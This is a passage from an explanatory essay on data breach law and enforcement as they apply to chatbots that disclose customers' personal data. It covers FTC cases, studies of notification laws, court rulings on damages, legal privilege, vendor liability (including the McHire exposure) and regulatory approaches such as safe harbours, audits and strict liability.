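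Breaking an order can be expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. The case also shows that an assessment can become a formality. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that time that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users. The Drizly order's stricter terms for assessors address this weakness, but outsiders can't easily tell how well they work, because Drizly had to send the FTC only the first assessment and provide later ones on request.

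State attorneys general can often impose financial penalties when the FTC can't. The education company Illuminate paid the FTC nothing in its settlement, but in November 2025 it agreed to pay California, Connecticut and New York a total of $5.1 million over the same breach. Insurers can apply pressure before a breach, for example by refusing to cover a company that doesn't use multifactor authentication.

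### What the studies measured

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is the best-known evidence that breach law works. The researchers used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, when most states adopted notification laws at different times, to compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that hadn't. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

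A law could have this effect in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies may improve their security to avoid sending notices. The study can't separate the two. Its data are also imperfect, because many victims never complain and many don't know how the thief got their details. In a survey cited in an earlier version of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues, 56% of victims didn't know.

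Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, extended the data to 2020 and tested individual parts of the laws. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built an artificial comparison state from a weighted mix of other states. The weights made its record of identity theft reports match the real state's record as closely as possible before the change. Any gap that opened afterwards was the estimated effect. The estimates were:

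| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notification law covers encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Company must notify the state attorney general | −9.6% |
| Law sets a deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| People can sue | −3.4% |
| No exception when harm is unlikely | +4.9% |

The figure for deadlines is less reliable than most because the artificial states matched the real ones much less closely before the deadline laws changed. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used data to 2015 and a simpler method, had different results from Kesari's on deadlines, encryption and the exception for unlikely harm. In both studies, notifying regulators and letting people sue were associated with less identity theft.

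The increase in the last row is surprising because it suggests that requiring more notices makes people less safe. Kesari tentatively suggests that a company has to investigate a breach before it can use the exception, and the tools and habits this requires also improve its security. If that's right, an exception could help with chatbots too, because a rental company that wanted to use it would have to find out what its assistant had disclosed.

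Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) are more pessimistic. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, they found that the number of breaches, their size, and later misuse of the data didn't fall after states passed breach notification laws. The result for the number of breaches is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, these laws make companies report breaches they would previously have kept quiet, so the count can rise even if security improves. This problem affects the finding on misuse less.

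Together, the studies suggest a small reduction in identity theft, but there is real doubt about whether better security caused it. The embarrassment of announcing a breach doesn't seem to give companies much reason to improve security, since research that Kesari cites found that share prices dip slightly after an announcement and then recover quickly.

These findings are hard to apply to a chatbot. A stranger who learns a customer's address in variant A probably won't commit identity theft, so better protection for addresses would hardly affect these figures. And the duty to notify a regulator, which Kesari found to be one of the more effective provisions, often applies only when a breach affects hundreds of people.

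### Limits on refunds and lawsuits

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and since 2021 it has also had more trouble getting refunds for consumers. For decades it had asked federal courts for refunds under a section of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions, which are orders to stop doing something. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section doesn't authorise refunds.

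The FTC can still seek money for customers through a slower procedure, but it must first win a case within the agency and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A rental company that failed to test its lookup tool was careless, but its conduct would be hard to call dishonest, so its customers would probably get no money through the FTC.

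Sargent's *Fight or Comply* lists low civil penalties among the reasons most companies settle with the FTC, along with the cost of litigation, the poor chance of winning and the risk to their reputation. Low penalties make settlements easier to reach, but they also do less to deter other companies.

Private plaintiffs have a different obstacle, which is that they must show concrete harm to sue for damages in federal court. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had flagged customers as possible terrorists because their first and last names matched names on a government list. This is the same kind of mistake as confusing two rental customers. TransUnion had sent the false alerts to businesses for 1,853 members of the class, and the Supreme Court let them sue. The other 6,332 had an alert in their file that TransUnion hadn't sent to anyone during the period in question. The Court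 held that they had suffered no concrete harm and couldn't sue for damages.

On that reasoning, customers whose records the rental company's assistant could have disclosed, but didn't, have no federal case. The customer whose record it did disclose is in a better position, because the Court named disclosure of private information as a harm that can be concrete without financial loss. But judges may not consider every detail private enough. In Baysal v. Midvale (2023), a case close to variant B, an insurer's online quote form automatically filled in people's driver's licence numbers for anyone who entered some basic information about them. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown a concrete injury and couldn't sue.

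State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on who can sue, and California lets individuals sue for fixed damages without proving financial loss. A deployer's legal risk from customers therefore depends partly on where those customers live.

### Findings that stay out of writing

The threat of a lawsuit can also make a company learn less from a breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others who respond to breaches. Companies often let an outside lawyer run the response and hire the investigators, because a court may then treat the investigators' work as confidential.

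After two court rulings made it less certain that investigators' reports would stay confidential, many lawyers decided it was safer to have no report. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes only three, the list becomes evidence against the company after the next breach. But without the list, technical staff have less to show managers when they ask for money, and future staff may not know what went wrong. Several lawyers were also least willing to commission a report when the company's security had been very poor and it had the most to learn.

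The interviews describe what lawyers do, but they don't measure how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. Many of the lawyers specialised in breaches and got their work through insurers, and these lawyers were the most likely to avoid reports. The problem persists, however. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes courts that remain sceptical of claims to confidentiality, and suggests that companies consider controlling who receives updates on an investigation.

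The same fear could discourage companies from testing chatbots before any breach occurs. If a tester writes a memo saying that the rental company's assistant confuses customers who share a name, and the company launches it anyway, the memo would be strong evidence for a customer who sues. A nervous lawyer might prefer that nobody run the test. Yet the FTC has treated a lack of testing as a failure in itself, so skipping the test also carries legal risk.

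Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. Staff could then write frankly, and plaintiffs and regulators would still get the facts. Record-keeping rules already have some effect. One lawyer said the firm prepares a separate report when European or health privacy law requires documentation.

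### A wrong reply sets off no alarm

Companies often learn of a data theft from outsiders. Drizly, for example, found out from media and social media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale. When a chatbot discloses personal data in a reply, outsiders have much less to find. The reply appears on one person's screen, and that person may not notice, not care, or worry about getting into trouble for having seen it.

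Because California's notification deadline starts only at discovery, a company that keeps no logs can save money by not looking for disclosures. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rental company's assistant discloses 100 licence numbers a year and recipients report 20 of them. Each disclosure the company knows about costs $500 in letters, identity theft services and staff time. A system of logs and reviews would cost $30,000 a year and find the other 80.

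Extra cost of looking = $30,000 + (80 × $500) = $70,000 a year

Suppose that if the company doesn't look, there is a 1% chance each year that a journalist or regulator uncovers the problem, which would cost it $5 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, so not looking is cheaper. At 2%, the expected cost is $100,000, and looking is cheaper. Looking also becomes more attractive if the company uses the logs to repair the lookup tool, because most of the 80 disclosures then won't recur the next year.

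The law can reduce a deployer's incentive to stay ignorant of a breach by making that ignorance a violation. The FTC alleged that Drizly failed to continually log and monitor its systems, and it made this allegation separately from those about the failures that let the hacker in. The federal health privacy rule goes further and treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". If California's statute had the same wording, a rental company couldn't delay its notification deadline by refusing to check for a breach.

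Complete logs also create a privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. A court can demand the logs even if nobody steals them. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

The rental company can detect most mix-ups without keeping whole conversations. For each lookup, its software could record which customer's account made the request and which account the booking belongs to. If they differ, the software would raise an alert and save that conversation for review. The company could delete the rest after a few days. This works only if customers log in or otherwise prove who they are. It also wouldn't catch an assistant that repeats something from its training data, because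 there is no lookup to record. The operator of a public chatbot would need to scan its replies for phone numbers and addresses, and a scanner can't always tell a business number from a private one.

A company should log less text and more about who received which record. Keeping no log would be hard to defend, since the company could use even a short one to identify whom to notify.

### Whose failure is it when the chatbot comes from a vendor?

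The FTC's 2014 case against GMR Transcription Services suggests that a company remains responsible for protecting data it gives to a contractor. GMR typed up audio recordings, including doctors' notes, and passed its medical work to a contractor in India. The contractor stored the files in readable text on a server that anyone could reach, and a search engine indexed some of them. The FTC alleged that GMR hadn't required the contractor to protect the files adequately and hadn't checked whether it did. The FTC's order named two of GMR's owners as well as the company.

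Olivia, a hiring chatbot used by McDonald's restaurants, raised a similar issue in 2025. It collects job applicants' details on McHire, a site run by the vendor Paradox.ai. About 90% of McDonald's franchises in the US use it, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* (2025). Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an administrator's page with "123456" as both the username and the password. They then found they could see other applicants' chats by changing an ID number in a request.

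The exposed system held about 64 million records, which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, according to Communications of the ACM. Someone could have taken all of them, but Paradox.ai said in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that five candidates' information had been viewed and none had leaked online. The company fixed the problem within hours of hearing from the researchers on June 30. It told Krebs on Security (2025) that no Social Security numbers were exposed. California's notification statute would probably not have applied even if a criminal had copied every record, provided the records held none of the other types of data the statute lists.

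The fault was in the server, not the language model. The server returned whichever record matched the number in the request, without checking whether the person asking was entitled to it. The rental company's lookup tool has nearly the same fault. The weak password was on a test account that nobody had used since 2019 and that Paradox.ai admitted it should have closed.

McDonald's blamed its vendor and said it had required an immediate repair. That's a reasonable response to a flaw in somebody else's software, but under the approach in GMR the FTC would also ask what McDonald's had done beforehand. A deployer that never asked for a security test would have trouble explaining why, since Carroll and Curry needed only a guessable password and a changed number. Franchises complicate this, because a restaurant owner has little control over a system that McDonald's chose.

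A deployer can set some security requirements for its vendor by contract. Drizly's order requires it to choose vendors that can protect customers' data and to bind them by contract to do so. For an assistant, useful terms would include a check that each customer is entitled to the record, access to the logs, prompt notice of any wrong disclosure, and a new test whenever the vendor changes the model. A deployer such as a rental company should still run its own test, because a contract can't prevent a faulty lookup.

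Contracts are less useful for recovering money because software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If a rental company pays $60,000 a year and a fault causes $5 million in losses, it may have to bear $4.94 million itself. A small deployer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Solove and Hartzog argue in a 2022 book, which Kesari discusses, that data security law focuses too much on companies that suffer breaches and too little on companies that make vulnerable software. The argument is persuasive when the flaw is inside a vendor's product. One repair by Paradox.ai protected applicants at thousands of restaurants, whose owners could have done little on their own. The argument is weaker when the deployer writes the connection to its own database, as the rental company may have done.

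### Detailed rules, safe harbours, audits and strict liability

Regulators can specify precautions instead of relying on a general duty of reasonable security. New York's Department of Financial Services has done this since 2017 for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses, and it tightened the rules in 2023. Firms must use multifactor authentication, limit access to data, test their systems for weaknesses every year and have a policy for vendors. Their senior officers must certify compliance annually or admit that the firm fell short. In October 2024 the department explained how the existing rules apply to risks from AI.

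Detailed rules address the complaint about fair notice, and a regulator can enforce them without waiting for a disclosure or proving injury. Critics usually object that such rules become outdated, as the FTC's old advice on changing passwords did. The FTC has never written a general set of detailed rules for data security. Sargent blames the special procedure that Congress requires for FTC rules on unfair practices, which includes hearings with evidence and rebuttals.

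Safe harbour laws reward precautions instead of requiring them. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognised security framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach. Supporters like this approach because it encourages companies to spend on security without forcing every small business to do so. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 offers less protection. It covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and shields them only from exemplary damages, the extra sum a court can award as punishment.

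In Texas, a business with fewer than 20 employees can qualify for the safe harbour with simple measures such as password policies and staff training. A small rental company could qualify without ever testing its chatbot. The law would help more with chatbots if the safe harbour also required a check on who is asking for a record.

California rules that took effect in January 2026 require annual cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant security risk. The largest must certify their first audit by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030, so there is no evidence yet of what the audits achieve. The auditor can be an employee who is independent of the work under review. The company sends the state's privacy agency a certification that it completed the audit, not the audit itself. The audits could therefore have the same problem as Facebook's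 assessments, although an auditor who asks to see how the assistant verifies customers could prevent a good deal of harm.

Strict liability would make a company pay for a disclosure however careful it had been. The law professor Danielle Citron defended this rule for large collections of personal data in a 2007 article. She compared these collections to reservoirs, whose owners were liable under nineteenth-century English law if the water escaped and flooded a neighbour. Under strict liability, nobody would have to argue about whether the company's security was reasonable. The company would have to count the full cost of disclosures both when choosing safeguards and when deciding whether to connect an assistant to its customer records at all.

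Under strict liability, a court would still have to decide how much a company owes someone whose address it disclosed to a stranger. Strict liability would also give companies even more reason not to keep logs. In the example with 100 disclosures, if the company owed each affected customer $2,000 on top of its other costs, finding the 80 hidden disclosures would cost it an extra $160,000. Strict liability could work for chatbots only if companies also had to log who received which record, with a penalty large enough that they wouldn't save money by failing to do so.

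For a company like the rental firm, a list of required precautions looks more promising than any of the other approaches alone. A regulator can check whether a lookup tool verifies the customer and whether anyone reviews the alerts, even if no customer has complained. The list would have to be short and cover controls in the systems around the model, which are likely to remain useful when the model changes.
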